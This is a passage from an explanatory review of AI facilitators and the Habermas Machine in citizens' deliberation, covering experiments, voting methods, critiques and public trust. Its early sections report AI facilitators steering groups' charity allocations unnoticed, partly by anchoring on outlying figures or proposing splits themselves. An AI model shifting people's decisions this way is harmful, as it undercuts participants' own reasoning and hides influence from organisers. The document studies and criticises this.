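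The AI did not change how much groups agreed, but it may have steered them, meaning that its interventions shifted what they decided, whether or not anyone intended this. In the second experiment, participants gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less after talking with the problem-spotting AI than after talking without AI, and 3.8 points less after talking with the summarising AI. An even split among the three charities would give each 33 per cent, so the larger shift is about a sixth of an equal share.

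Parisi and colleagues searched the transcripts for an explanation and noticed that the AI often restated the allocations members had proposed. If one of these was far from the others, repeating it could make it an anchor, a number that pulls later judgements towards it.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara are dividing £100,000 among a pedestrian crossing, street trees and benches. Ana wants £40,000 for the crossing, Ben wants £35,000 and Cara wants £5,000. Without AI, Ana and Ben explain why the crossing matters, Cara is persuaded, and they settle on £35,000. With AI, the facilitator writes, "We have proposals of £40,000, £35,000 and £5,000 for the crossing. Is there a figure in between that everyone could accept?" The summary is accurate, but it makes Cara's figure one end of an official-looking range, and the group settles on £25,000 without Cara having to defend her proposal.

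All three agree completely in both versions, so a consensus measure gives both versions the same score, even though the crossing has lost £10,000. This is also why steering could occur in the charity experiment without changing the consensus score.

The example covers one group, but the average across many groups moves only if the outlying proposals tend to lie on the same side. If some groups have someone like Cara and others have someone who wants to spend £90,000 on the crossing, the effects largely cancel out. A neutral facilitator could therefore lower one charity's share and raise another's, depending on whether outlying supporters or outlying critics of each charity were more common.

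One transcript shows how this might happen. A member proposed giving two animal charities 40 per cent each and an orphans' charity 20 per cent. Another proposed 50, 50 and nothing, adding "but I can definitely change". Gemini restated both proposals. The first member then offered to go up to 50, and Gemini put 50, 50 and nothing to the group, asking whether anyone wanted to argue for a smaller share for the orphans. Nobody did, and everyone had accepted the split within a minute and a half of its first mention, with more than two minutes of discussion left. All three members liked animals best, so they might have ended up there anyway, but they chose the most extreme proposal even though the member who made it had been willing to change it.

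The AI can also introduce the number itself. GPT-5 mini opened another discussion by offering three splits, one labelled "urgent need", before any member had proposed anything. The first substantive reply was "option b". This is a clearer case of the AI taking over the group's work, and designers can prevent it by forbidding the AI to suggest figures.

Parisi and colleagues describe the steering analysis as exploratory, meaning they had not planned the experiment around it. With nine charities and two kinds of facilitator, they had 18 chances to find a shift. Both shifts for the Global Fund for Women had p-values below 0.001, which is hard to attribute to the number of comparisons alone. But the test treats every observation as independent, and each group took part in all three conditions, so the true uncertainty may be larger.

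The evidence for anchoring is weaker than the evidence for a shift. The drop was larger with the AI told to spot problems and ask questions than with the one told to summarise. The questioning AI also sometimes repeated a member's proposal, but a summariser would probably do this more. Parisi and colleagues also point out that the AI moved allocations most for charities on which people already differed widely. This fits anchoring, but it also fits chance, because averages of widely spread numbers vary more from one sample to the next.

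Another possible explanation for the shift, when the AI asked people for reasons, is that they found it easier to justify giving to a charity with a concrete purpose. In one discussion without AI, a member thought the women's charity was "too vague". If requests for reasons made more people notice this, part of the shift would have come from their own reasoning. An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly deciding whether the AI repeats an outlying proposal.

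The AI moved money in a direction that no member or organiser had chosen. This is a concern even though there is no correct allocation, so nobody can say the decisions got worse. Participants could not have noticed the shift, because each group saw only its own discussion. It shows up only when someone compares many groups with and without the AI, which a city running a single assembly would not normally do.

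### Facilitators that say less

If long and frequent messages cause some of these problems, a quieter AI might be better. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026) produced one without setting out to in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*. They had 144 groups of three discuss a policy, negotiate over money and agree on a charity. An AI facilitator joined each discussion, with instructions the researchers had written by hand for each task. An LLM then read those conversations and the participants' feedback, drafted rules for facilitators and revised them over 30 rounds. In each round, a second LLM compared the latest rules with the previous ones by judging what each set would have the AI do at the same moment. The researchers had checked this LLM's judgments against those of human raters.

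The process produced 53 rules, many of them about restraint. Under these, the AI should stay silent during quick exchanges, hold back when one member has asked another something, and not restate agreements the group has already reached. When it speaks, it should usually ask one person one question. It should not treat the first concrete proposal as the group's goal, and it should ask questions instead of offering numerical templates, which might anchor the decision.

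Liu and colleagues then tried the rules with 154 new groups, using the same tasks and the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. The new facilitator sent 4.0 messages per discussion instead of 5.3 and wrote 144 words instead of 203. Participants reported less friction and anger (1.42 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.60) and felt very slightly more comfortable speaking. Groups did about as well at the tasks as before. For example, 84 per cent agreed unanimously on a charity, compared with 88 per cent, a difference that chance could explain.

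In the second round, when the AI intervened less, participants seemed to get on slightly better with one another but rated the facilitator lower, especially on whether it had made the discussion productive. They had been more sceptical about AI facilitators beforehand than first-round participants, which accounts for most of the lower ratings but not all of the drop on productivity. Among people who had been keen on an AI facilitator, those who ended up dissatisfied had heard less from it than those who were satisfied.

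This fits the charity experiments, where people preferred the wordier models. Participants may give a facilitator credit for work they can see and not notice when it stays out of a good conversation. An organiser who chose an AI by satisfaction ratings could end up with one that talks too much.

The new facilitator, which says less, may also let more arithmetic errors through. In the negotiation, groups agreed to shares that did not add up to the pot in 12 of 138 deals with the new facilitator and 3 of 130 with the old. Liu and colleagues treat this difference as only suggestive, because it is not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes they tested. An assembly could have the AI check such sums without giving up any of its own reasoning.

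All of these comparisons are between two sets of people who took part at different times. Neither set included groups without AI or with a human facilitator. Participants' views on the policy moved by 0.15 points on a five-point scale with both versions, but without a control group we can't tell whether the AI contributed to the change.

### What each task can tell an assembly

An AI facilitator seems most useful when group members know different things and start from different positions, as they did when choosing a professor. When everyone leaned toward the same wrong answer, the facilitator brought out more facts but didn't change the decision. When everyone had the same facts and no answer was correct, it didn't change how much they agreed, though it may have shifted the outcome.

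An assembly contains all of these situations, sometimes in one afternoon. In the discussion about the high street, a member who drives a disabled relative into town may know something the others do not, and an AI that nudges her to speak could help everyone. Members share most of the other facts from the briefing. Weighing cleaner air against shop income is closer to the charity task, and a summary could shift the result most there. An organiser could reasonably let the AI nudge people throughout but have a person, or the members themselves, sum up disagreements about values.

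Even this goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The participants were strangers typing to each other for a few minutes, and most had a financial reason to agree or find a right answer. People who meet face to face over several weekends have time to notice that a summary has misrepresented them, but also to get used to the AI and stop checking it.

### The missing human facilitator

Neither Córdova and colleagues nor Parisi and colleagues included a human facilitator. Both groups argue that most meetings have none because of the cost, so an AI only has to be better than no facilitator. This is reasonable for a five-minute staff meeting, but less so for a citizens' assembly, where trained people already facilitate.

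The human facilitators in Alsobay and colleagues' study were ordinary participants with a few lines of instruction, and nearly a quarter of them never addressed anyone by name. The AI got more facts out of its groups than they did. A professional facilitator, who typically charges $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States, might have done as well as the AI with far fewer words. The nearest evidence about moderators in real deliberation concerns a much simpler system, the Stanford platform's automated moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) cites a Finnish trial in which opinions shifted about as much with that system as with human moderators.

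Without a human comparison, it is also unclear whether steering is a problem with AI or with facilitation in general. A person who writes everyone's figures on a flip chart would presumably create the same anchor. Parisi and colleagues note that using one AI throughout removes the differences between individual facilitators, which makes the experiment cleaner. In an assembly, those differences offer some protection, because facilitators at twenty tables will have different habits, and some of their influence will cancel out when the tables' results are combined. The same AI at every table could push all twenty in the same direction.

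None of these experiments had the AI send its suggestions only to a human facilitator, an arrangement that an assembly might find easiest to accept. The facilitator could pass on useful suggestions and discard misleading summaries before members saw them, but a busy facilitator might read out whatever appeared on the screen.

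## AI that writes the group's statement

The Habermas Machine sums up the views of a small group whose members never talk to each other, whereas a facilitator sums up from time to time while people talk. Each member writes to the system in private, and it produces a group statement that all of them might endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) described experiments on the system with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Deliberation scholars have argued about the paper since it was published.

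The method is a form of caucus mediation. In a labour dispute, a caucus mediator might talk to the union and the employer in separate rooms and then propose a deal both could accept. This helps when people would posture in front of each other or are afraid to say what they think. But it also means nobody has to answer anyone else's argument.

### How the machine produces a statement

Groups usually had five members and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A round went like this:

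1. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private, usually with reasons. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A smaller model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system holds an election using the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners, typically four.
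5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the chosen statement.
7. The system drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the first chosen statement. It holds its predicted elections again, and the members rank the results.
8. The members say whether they prefer the first chosen statement or the revised one.

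The model writes 64 drafts in four sets of 16. Before the members see any of them, predicted votes eliminate 60, leaving one winner from each set. The predictions are based on a paragraph from each member.

Both models are versions of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model from 2022. In 2023 the researchers trained them on the responses of 2,473 people. The drafting model learned from statements that earlier participants rated highly, and the predicting model learned from those participants' rankings. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues say that the predicted election contributed most to the endorsement the statements received. The specially trained Chinchilla also did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was only given instructions. A system built on the models of December 2026 would probably write better statements than either.

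### A small election

Suppose Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan and Eve have written about the high street, and the model has drafted three statements:

- **Weekend A:** "We should close the street to cars at weekends."
- **Weekend B:** "Cars should stay off the street on Saturdays and Sundays."
- **Charge:** "The street should stay open, but drivers should pay to use it."

The smaller model predicts these rankings:

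| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Weekend A | Weekend B | Charge |
| Ben | Weekend A | Weekend B | Charge |
| Cara | Weekend B | Weekend A | Charge |
| Dan | Charge | Weekend A | Weekend B |
| Eve | Charge | Weekend B | Weekend A |

Three of the five would rather close the street at weekends than charge drivers. But if only first choices counted, Weekend A and Charge would tie with two votes each, and a coin toss could select Charge, the statement most of the group likes least. Without Weekend B, Cara would vote for Weekend A, which would win 3–2. If there were a third version of the weekend idea that Ben liked best, Charge would win with two votes to one for each of the others.

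A language model that writes 16 statements from the same five opinions is likely to produce some that are nearly identical. If these could split the vote, the result would depend on how many versions of each idea the model wrote.

The Habermas Machine avoids this by using the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time:

| Comparison | Result | Who prefers the winner |
|---|---|---|
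| Weekend A against Charge | 3–2 | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Weekend B against Charge | 3–2 | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Weekend A against Weekend B | 3–2 | Ana, Ben, Dan |

Weekend A wins because it beats both of the others. Either weekend version would have beaten Charge without the other, so the group would still have chosen the weekend closure. Voting theorists call the two versions clones because every member ranks them next to each other. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, since X can beat Y, Y can beat Z and Z can beat X. The Schulze method then compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its narrowest win.

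This is still a majority rule. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) doubt that such a rule is the right way to find common ground. They would give every part of the group a veto in proportion to its size. A share *t* of the members could block a statement if they all preferred the same set of alternatives to it, and that set made up more than 1 − *t* of all the alternatives.

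Suppose the model has drafted ten statements. Ana, Ben and Cara rank daily closure of the street first, while Dan and Eve both prefer the same seven other statements to it. The Schulze method chooses daily closure, because three of the five people prefer it to every other statement. Dan and Eve are 40 per cent of the group, so under the veto rule they can block daily closure if they both prefer the same 60 per cent or more of the statements to it, with exactly 60 per cent not being enough. They agree on seven of the ten, so they can block it.

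Chooi and colleagues also show that protection against vote-splitting can backfire. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that members consider interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. The 99 count as one option, so a narrow majority that prefers the insult can make it win. The protection holds only if every member ranks the similar statements next to each other, which real people won't always do. The tests used preferences that ChatGPT made up for imaginary people, so they show that the Schulze method can choose a divisive statement, but not how often it does so in real groups.

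A voting rule can only choose among the drafts it receives. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) makes this objection to the Habermas Machine, which has no procedure for making its drafts fair to everyone. Tessler and colleagues largely accept the point in their 2026 essay. They prevented the model from proposing identical statements but did nothing else to vary the drafts. If Eve wrote about disabled parking and no draft mentions it, ranking the drafts cannot add it, so she has to raise it again in her critique.

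### What the experiments found

To compare the AI with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and offered a bonus for statements their group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time.

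The human mediators were lay people, and a professional might have done better. This experiment also had no critique round, so it compared first drafts, whereas a human mediator would normally take a draft back to the parties and revise it. The AI's statements were about 20 per cent longer, and participants tended to favour longer statements, but the AI's lead in endorsement remained after the researchers adjusted for length.

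A separate panel of 155 people judged the AI's statements to be clearer, more informative and less influenced by the writer's opinion. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. So the AI seems to have been better at writing and at sounding impartial, but not noticeably better at representing the people who disagreed.

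In three further samples, 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques to the first one 64 to 68 per cent of the time. Because people may like a text more when they have worked on it, the researchers ran another experiment in which all 245 participants wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that was not given them. Participants ranked the statements based on their critiques higher. This is probably the best evidence that citizens' own thinking influenced the final text.

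Members' opinions also moved closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentage of members on one side of a question and the percentage on the other. This gap rose by about eight points on average. In one sample, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

In groups of five, an average rise of eight points is equivalent to only one person joining the majority in every five discussions. A 3–2 split scores 20 and a 4–1 split scores 60, so that switch adds 40 points to one discussion.

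To test whether the AI's statements mattered, the researchers had another 372 people read and rate one another's opinions instead. Group agreement did not change, which suggests that seeing what others think is not enough to bring people together. But this is weak evidence about conversation, because the participants could not ask questions or reply. They also wrote no critiques, so they had less reason to reconsider. In the earlier experiment, groups also seemed to converge after rounds in which they preferred the human mediator's statement, so caucus mediation may have this effect whether the mediator is a human or an AI.

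### How much the minority counted

Tessler and colleagues measured how much weight the statements gave to each side. They used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then placed each opinion and statement on a line between "yes, I agree" and "no, I disagree". On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statement, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised one.

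Suppose the majority's opinions sit at +1 on this line and the minority's at −1. The first statement would be at 0.71 − 0.29 = 0.42 and the revised one at 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, which is closer to the minority but still on the majority's side. Tessler and colleagues think that the first statement appeals to the majority and prompts the minority to object, and that the revision takes those objections into account.

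This is good evidence that the AI does not simply ignore dissenters. But a statement could move towards Dan and Eve by adding "some of us are less sure", without including their reasons for objecting. The measure is also rough, because a text's place on the line explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed or disagreed.

The minority gained influence over the statement's wording, but people's own views moved more often toward the majority. Support for the majority's side grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, and support for the minority's side grew in 20 to 26 per cent. If an assembly votes afterwards, the change in views may matter more than the change in wording.

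### A virtual assembly of 200 people

Most participants came from a website that recruits people for online tasks. For a more representative test, the researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, to recruit 200 people who resembled the British population. These recruits met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions through the Habermas Machine. They had no expert witnesses and no time set aside for learning about the issues.

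The statements were about as popular as before, and group agreement rose again. Opinion across the whole assembly also moved in a consistent direction on five of the nine questions, though the researchers call the evidence for three of these shifts marginal.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
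| Encourage national pride (marginal) | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage (marginal) | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero (marginal) | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the rise could be due to chance.

Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning towards a proposal also moved further towards it. They found no clear relationship and concluded that bias in the AI did not cause the shifts. This makes crude steering unlikely. But the check covered only which side each statement favoured, so it could miss an AI that argued more convincingly for one side in every group. Every group also used the AI, so we can't tell from this study how the same people's views would have changed if they had written down their opinions and thought about the questions for an hour without it.

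### What the citizens did

Each participant formed an opinion, wrote down their reasons, criticized a draft and ranked alternatives, which is more than most opinion polls require. The system compared the five opinions, decided which points they had in common, came up with the compromises and discarded most of them. Participants saw one another's reasons only in the AI's wording.

The process comes reasonably close to Goodin's idea of "deliberation within", since members had to consider a text that took account of other people's views. It is much further from the conditions in Mercier and Sperber's theory, in which people reason best when an opponent tests their argument. Eve could criticise the draft, but Ana never had to answer her criticism.

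In surveys after each round, participants said their view had not changed in 60.3 per cent of rounds and had moved closer to the group's in 30.1 per cent. Yet in 66.6 per cent of rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. If the 60.3 and 66.6 per cent figures cover the same rounds, then in at least 27 per cent of rounds participants preferred the group's text to their own while saying they had not changed their minds.

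One explanation is that the AI expressed the citizens' existing views better than they had. They had only five minutes to write, while the AI had dozens of drafts to choose from. Someone with a clear view but little writing practice could benefit a lot. Another explanation is that the AI found wording nobody minded, which may have left out what they cared about most. The percentages fit both explanations, which have opposite implications for the citizens' reasoning.

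Tessler and colleagues also found that the more a participant endorsed the final statement, the more closely their later opinion followed the initial opinions of the others in the group. They take this to suggest that a good statement of common ground helps people change their perspective. Another possible explanation is that more agreeable people both endorse the statement and move towards the group.

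In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about the issue and about other viewpoints, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view. These are participants' own ratings, and the study did not test whether they understood the issue or their opponents better at the end. A short quiz, or asking members to state the other side's best argument, would have been more convincing.

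### Is it deliberation if nobody talks?

In his Communications of the ACM essay, Henrik Skaug Sætra asks readers to imagine people in separate pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. He thinks it is misguided to call this deliberation. Disagreements and emotional reactions help people see what others value, and in his view a process that avoids them loses much of what is democratically useful. Palomo Hernández thinks the system reduces citizens to suppliers of input, and calls the participant a "political patient" rather than a political agent.

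In Science, Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may lose the body language and relationship-building of meeting in person. In a 2026 essay they add, citing Sætra, that trust, empathy and reciprocity may also suffer. But they reply that writing in private frees people from the pressure to say what others want to hear, and that it is an open question whether a good proposal requires good relationships. They also point out that decisions affect many people who never get a seat in a face-to-face assembly, so including more of them is a benefit to weigh against the loss.

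The last point is fair, though it depends on a scale the machine has not reached. The essay's other evidence is weaker. Tessler and colleagues cite a study by Gelauff and others in which people rated online discussions with the Stanford platform's automated moderator as highly as those with human moderators. The ratings included whether they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. But these participants talked to one another, so the study supports using an automated moderator but is not evidence for removing the conversation.

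Sætra is therefore right that the experiments did not show deliberation in the full sense, and the developers are right that this doesn't make the result useless. Two companies settling a contract may not need to understand each other's values, but townspeople deciding the future of their high street probably do, because the two sides will have to go on living together.

### Must it end in agreement?

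Palomo Hernández objects that the machine makes agreement the purpose of deliberation. A group that concludes its differences are irreconcilable has failed by the system's standard, though in a democracy it may have learned something important. He also thinks the system treats its final text as settled, when democratic decisions should always remain open to challenge.

Palomo Hernández accuses the designers of misreading Habermas. They wrote in *Science* that, for Habermas, agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández replies that Habermas wants people to be open to reaching agreement but doesn't require the discussion to produce it. Alessandro Volpe takes a similar view in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2025). He thinks AI can benefit deliberation but questions what kind of agreement a consensus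 generator produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with citizens' autonomy in reasoning with one another.

Habermas agreed with his defenders. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about a report in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, says that the researchers used his name without his approval and that he thought they had misunderstood his theory. Google DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use the name for any future project. The European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025) treats the episode as a warning about who controls digital public spaces. The literature still uses the name for the system, including in its developers' 2026 essay.

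The developers answer that common ground need not mean that everyone holds the same view. Tessler and colleagues write that people may endorse a statement because it fairly describes the outcome, including what remains in dispute. The 2026 essay defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not believe it deeply. A statement could set out where the group agrees and disagrees, which would give the next discussion an agenda. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also notes that different instructions could make the machine highlight disagreement.

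This reply shows that such a system need not force agreement. It does little to defend the system the researchers tested, which they trained to maximise endorsement and judged partly by whether groups converged. A member who thinks the group is deeply divided can say so in a critique, but cannot reject every statement and end the round without a group statement. Adding "we do not agree, and here is why" to the ballot would be a simple remedy.

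Accepting this reply also means accepting part of Volpe's argument. Ana may endorse "we should make the street safer" because she wants fewer cars, while Dan endorses it because he wants better lighting. They have common ground in the developers' sense, but neither has persuaded the other of anything. Their agreement can be a good basis for a next step, but Habermas meant much more by reaching an understanding.

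The objection about the final text goes too far. The developers treat the AI's texts as proposals and do not intend them to become binding policy on their own, and nothing in the software prevents a group from reopening a question. A council that receives a neat statement with high approval may still treat it as final, but that depends on the council rather than the software.

### Whose questions and whose votes

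The researchers wrote 175 questions, had Chinchilla generate 10,000 more like them, and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, leaving about 5,500. Palomo Hernández objects that this lets the AI and its designers set the political agenda, which citizens should control. He also acknowledges that the questions are not really part of the tool, since a group could bring its own. His objection therefore applies to the experiments, and also to any public authority that sets an assembly's topic without asking anyone.

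His charge that the machine uses a utilitarian standard of fairness is out of date because it rests on a 2022 predecessor, which added up how much each person was likely to agree with a statement. The 2024 version counts rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues explain in their essay that adding up scores assumes one person's strength of feeling is comparable with another's, and rewards people who exaggerate. Chooi and colleagues' objection that a bare majority can override everyone else applies much better to the newer system.

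Equal votes can also be unfair when people have different amounts at stake, as Spang and Coeckelbergh point out in a letter to Science, *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. Closing the high street may slightly inconvenience Ana but keep Eve, who uses a wheelchair, from getting to the chemist. In a conversation Eve could explain this, and Ana might change her mind. In the predicted election, Eve's ranking counts no more than anyone else's. Her critique can influence the next drafts, but Ana sees her reasons only if the AI includes them. Changing the voting rule to favour the minority would not solve this, because the person with the most at stake might be in the majority.

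The votes also have to be the members' own, but the system discards 60 of the 64 drafts in each stage based on its predictions about members. The developers acknowledge in their essay that these predictions could be less accurate for people who do not write in standard English or struggle to explain their views. Over-65s were underrepresented in the training data, although the system worked equally well with the representative sample. The developers propose showing members the predictions about them and letting them correct mistakes. This would be an improvement because it would give members back some control over a stage they currently can't see.

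The developers also acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere. Someone who learned how it responds could exaggerate their opinion to move the statement toward their view. The system also doesn't check facts, so a false claim that several members share can end up in the group's text. A human assembly has the same problems, but another member there might notice them.

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, object more broadly to treating democratic problems as technical ones. They worry that this depoliticises the problems and bypasses the organisations, such as parties and unions, that normally connect citizens with government. But a citizens' assembly without AI bypasses these organisations too. The concern becomes more serious if a cheap tool leads a government to consult individuals often and organisations rarely.

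### What has been learned since 2024

Most later studies examine parts of the process rather than repeating the experiment. On the *Habermolt* platform, where agents speak for absent users, the agents can write candidate statements, so a single central model no longer decides what is on the ballot. Low and colleagues compared this method with nine other ways of producing a group statement from the same opinions. AI judges rated each statement on whether the agents would recognise it as their own and whether a policymaker could draft a policy from it. No method scored best on both. The test covered only ten deliberations and no person judged the results, but the finding fits the developers' worry that a system seeking wide approval will produce bland statements.

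A group statement also depends on who wrote the opinions that go into it. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, on a scale where 1 means the same. Opinions that AI agents wrote from stored notes alone scored 0.745, compared with 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a group statement built from opinions like these would show agreement that came partly from the language model. In the Habermas Machine, by contrast, people wrote their own opinions.

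AI can make a group's language vaguer even when it isn't the mediator. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) describes experiments in which agents joined human groups as ordinary members. In some conditions, where people resisted the AI's wording least, the groups converged strongly, but on wording that was more abstract, less informative and less rooted in human experience. This seems to conflict with the Science study, in which outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements *more* informative than the human mediators'. The results may differ because the machine worked from paragraphs of reasons and its statements had to win an election. No one has tested whether its statements would stay informative with a thousand contributors.

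People may not recognise the agreement a system reports. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) describes a Dutch civic association that tried Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's short comments and software finds the comments that every cluster of opinion supports. The association's leader saw no connection between the comments Polis identified as consensus, and the association stopped using the platform. Connor calls such results "illusions of consensus" and extends the criticism to tools that use language models. The Habermas Machine does better in one respect, because it writes a connected text that members can criticise. But a fluent text could also make it harder to notice when agreement is thin.

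Predictions of agreement need particular caution. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* replayed 100 human discussions of a logic puzzle, with an AI agent in place of each participant. The share of groups that reached full agreement was 34 to 44 percentage points higher among the agents than among the humans, and agreement did not reliably indicate a correct answer. The Habermas Machine predicts rankings and does not simulate conversations, so these figures do not apply to it directly. But the result is a good reason to keep the steps in which the members themselves rank and criticise the statements, even if a better model makes those steps seem unnecessary.

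In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues, who developed the machine, suggest in passing that a human facilitator could use it to write drafts and edit them before showing them to the group. This is the most promising arrangement because it keeps the AI's speed at drafting and lets the people who have to live with a compromise work it out themselves. The five could argue about the weekend closure in the same room, with the draft in front of them. Eve could say what is missing, Ana would have to reply, and they could change the sentence together. The Science experiments did not test this arrangement.

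## Whether citizens trust the process and see the outcome as their own

Eve has to accept the invitation before she can ask for a change to the draft. Some people may stay at home when they learn that an AI will do part of the work. Others may come but doubt that it treats everyone fairly, or read the final text and not recognise it as theirs. Willingness to take part, trust in the process and ownership of the result are separate, and one can be high while another is low. Ana might trust the AI to summarise accurately and still feel that the conclusions are not her own. Dan might feel that a recommendation is entirely his even though the AI came up with its main compromise. He would be partly mistaken, because ownership also depends on who did the reasoning.

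### Who stays away

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,850 adults in Germany, using quotas to match the population by age, gender, region and education. The experiment covered twelve tasks in an online deliberation, such as choosing the participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. Each person read descriptions of six tasks, picked at random. AI did the work in three of the descriptions and humans did it in the other three, with the wording otherwise almost identical. After each description, people rated how interested they would be in taking part and the quality they expected, for example whether they would trust the process and whether people like them would struggle to get heard.

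When humans did the task, 47.4 per cent of answers showed a willingness to take part, compared with 40.0 per cent when AI did it. The share of answers that rated expected quality above the midpoint fell from 56.9 to 47.5 per cent. The effect sizes are small, roughly 0.15 for willingness and 0.22 for quality, but an organiser would notice having about 16 per cent fewer willing people.

People rated AI clearly lower than humans for summarising contributions, structuring arguments and combining opinions, the tasks where researchers tend to see the most promise for AI. They rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking, possibly because fact-checking, unlike summarising, doesn't involve deciding how to present a member's opinion.

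The gap in willingness varied widely with people's views of AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch estimate that it would be about 0.56 points among people two points more worried than average about the risks of AI, almost twice the average gap of 0.30, and close to zero among people two points less worried. The gap was also smaller among people who saw benefits in AI or thought that it could develop a personality or a sense of humour. Views about technology in general made no difference. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch also asked those who had rejected an AI format at least once for their reasons, and used a language model to sort the answers. Of these 761 people, 45 per cent mentioned distrust or fear of AI, and 13 per cent said they preferred dealing with humans.

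They call this a new "deliberative divide" because it differs from the familiar ones. Deliberation already attracts people who are interested in politics and enjoy hard thinking, and it did so in this survey whether AI or humans facilitated. AI adds a barrier that depends on what people believe about the technology, whatever their education or income. A citizens' assembly that matches the census perfectly could therefore still contain too few sceptics, because the census doesn't record distrust of AI. Organisers could add a question about AI to the registration form and use the answers to balance the group.

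The survey measured stated interest, and people often don't do what they say they would. Each respondent also read about both AI and human facilitators, so many probably realised that the study was comparing them, which may have widened the gap. The data are from one country in February 2025, and attitudes to AI differ between countries and may have changed since.

### Disliking the idea and liking the experience

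These results seem to contradict the charity experiments, where people who had used an AI facilitator preferred it, and the Habermas Machine study, where participants chose the AI's statement more often than the human mediator's. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their respondents had only read about AI and may become more favourable once they have used it. But most residents have to respond to an invitation before they get that experience. In the survey, people who used AI more often were only slightly less put off from taking part, and they did not expect AI-run deliberation to be any better.

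The experiments mostly recruited people who had signed up for paid online studies. Anyone strongly opposed to talking with an AI could have left, in which case their ratings are missing from the average.

Another difference is that the German survey compared AI with human moderators, whereas the charity experiments compared it with no facilitator. Both sets of results would be consistent with people liking a human facilitator best, an AI second and no facilitator least.

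A city could test the effect on real decisions to register by mentioning AI in a random half of its invitation letters. Suppose it sends 10,000 letters, and 150 of the 5,000 people who get the ordinary version (3 per cent) register. If mentioning AI reduced registrations by the same proportion as in the survey, about 127 people would register from the other half. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, so several cities would have to combine their results.

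Leaving AI out of the letter would only delay the problem until the first meeting. Members who learn then that an AI will record them may reasonably wonder whether the organisers left out anything else. Chwalisz and colleagues warn that introducing technology where people distrust it can damage trust in the whole process. They compare it with electronic voting, which works technically but has met resistance because people distrust it.

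### Esch-sur-Alzette: correcting the AI at the table

One response to distrust of AI summaries is to let people correct them before anyone else uses them. The multilingual assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette used a tool, Dembrane, that allows this. MacDonald-Nelson and Terry (2026) describe the process in *Deliberation in Europe’s Most Multilingual Country*. At the start of a small-group discussion, the facilitator scanned a code and put a phone in the middle of the table. The app transcribed the conversation without identifying the speakers, and members could pause it to speak off the record. Afterwards the AI produced an analysis, and the members and facilitator reviewed it together and corrected anything it had misrepresented. The tool could then translate the analysis for the plenary session at the end of the day.

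The AI had more influence here than a note-taker usually does. The organisers had planned to mix languages within each small group, but interpreting slowed the talk and some members hesitated to speak, so after the first session they grouped people mainly by language. The French-speaking and Luxembourgish-speaking groups therefore learned each other's reasons partly from the AI's summaries, though human interpreters also worked in the plenary.

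Participants checking the analysis at the table catch some errors more easily than others. A French speaker can see that the French analysis has garbled her point about benches, but she may not be able to check the English version. People also notice a wrong sentence more easily than a missing point, especially if the point was someone else's. The app protected privacy by not recording who had spoken, but this makes it harder to find out afterwards whose points were included.

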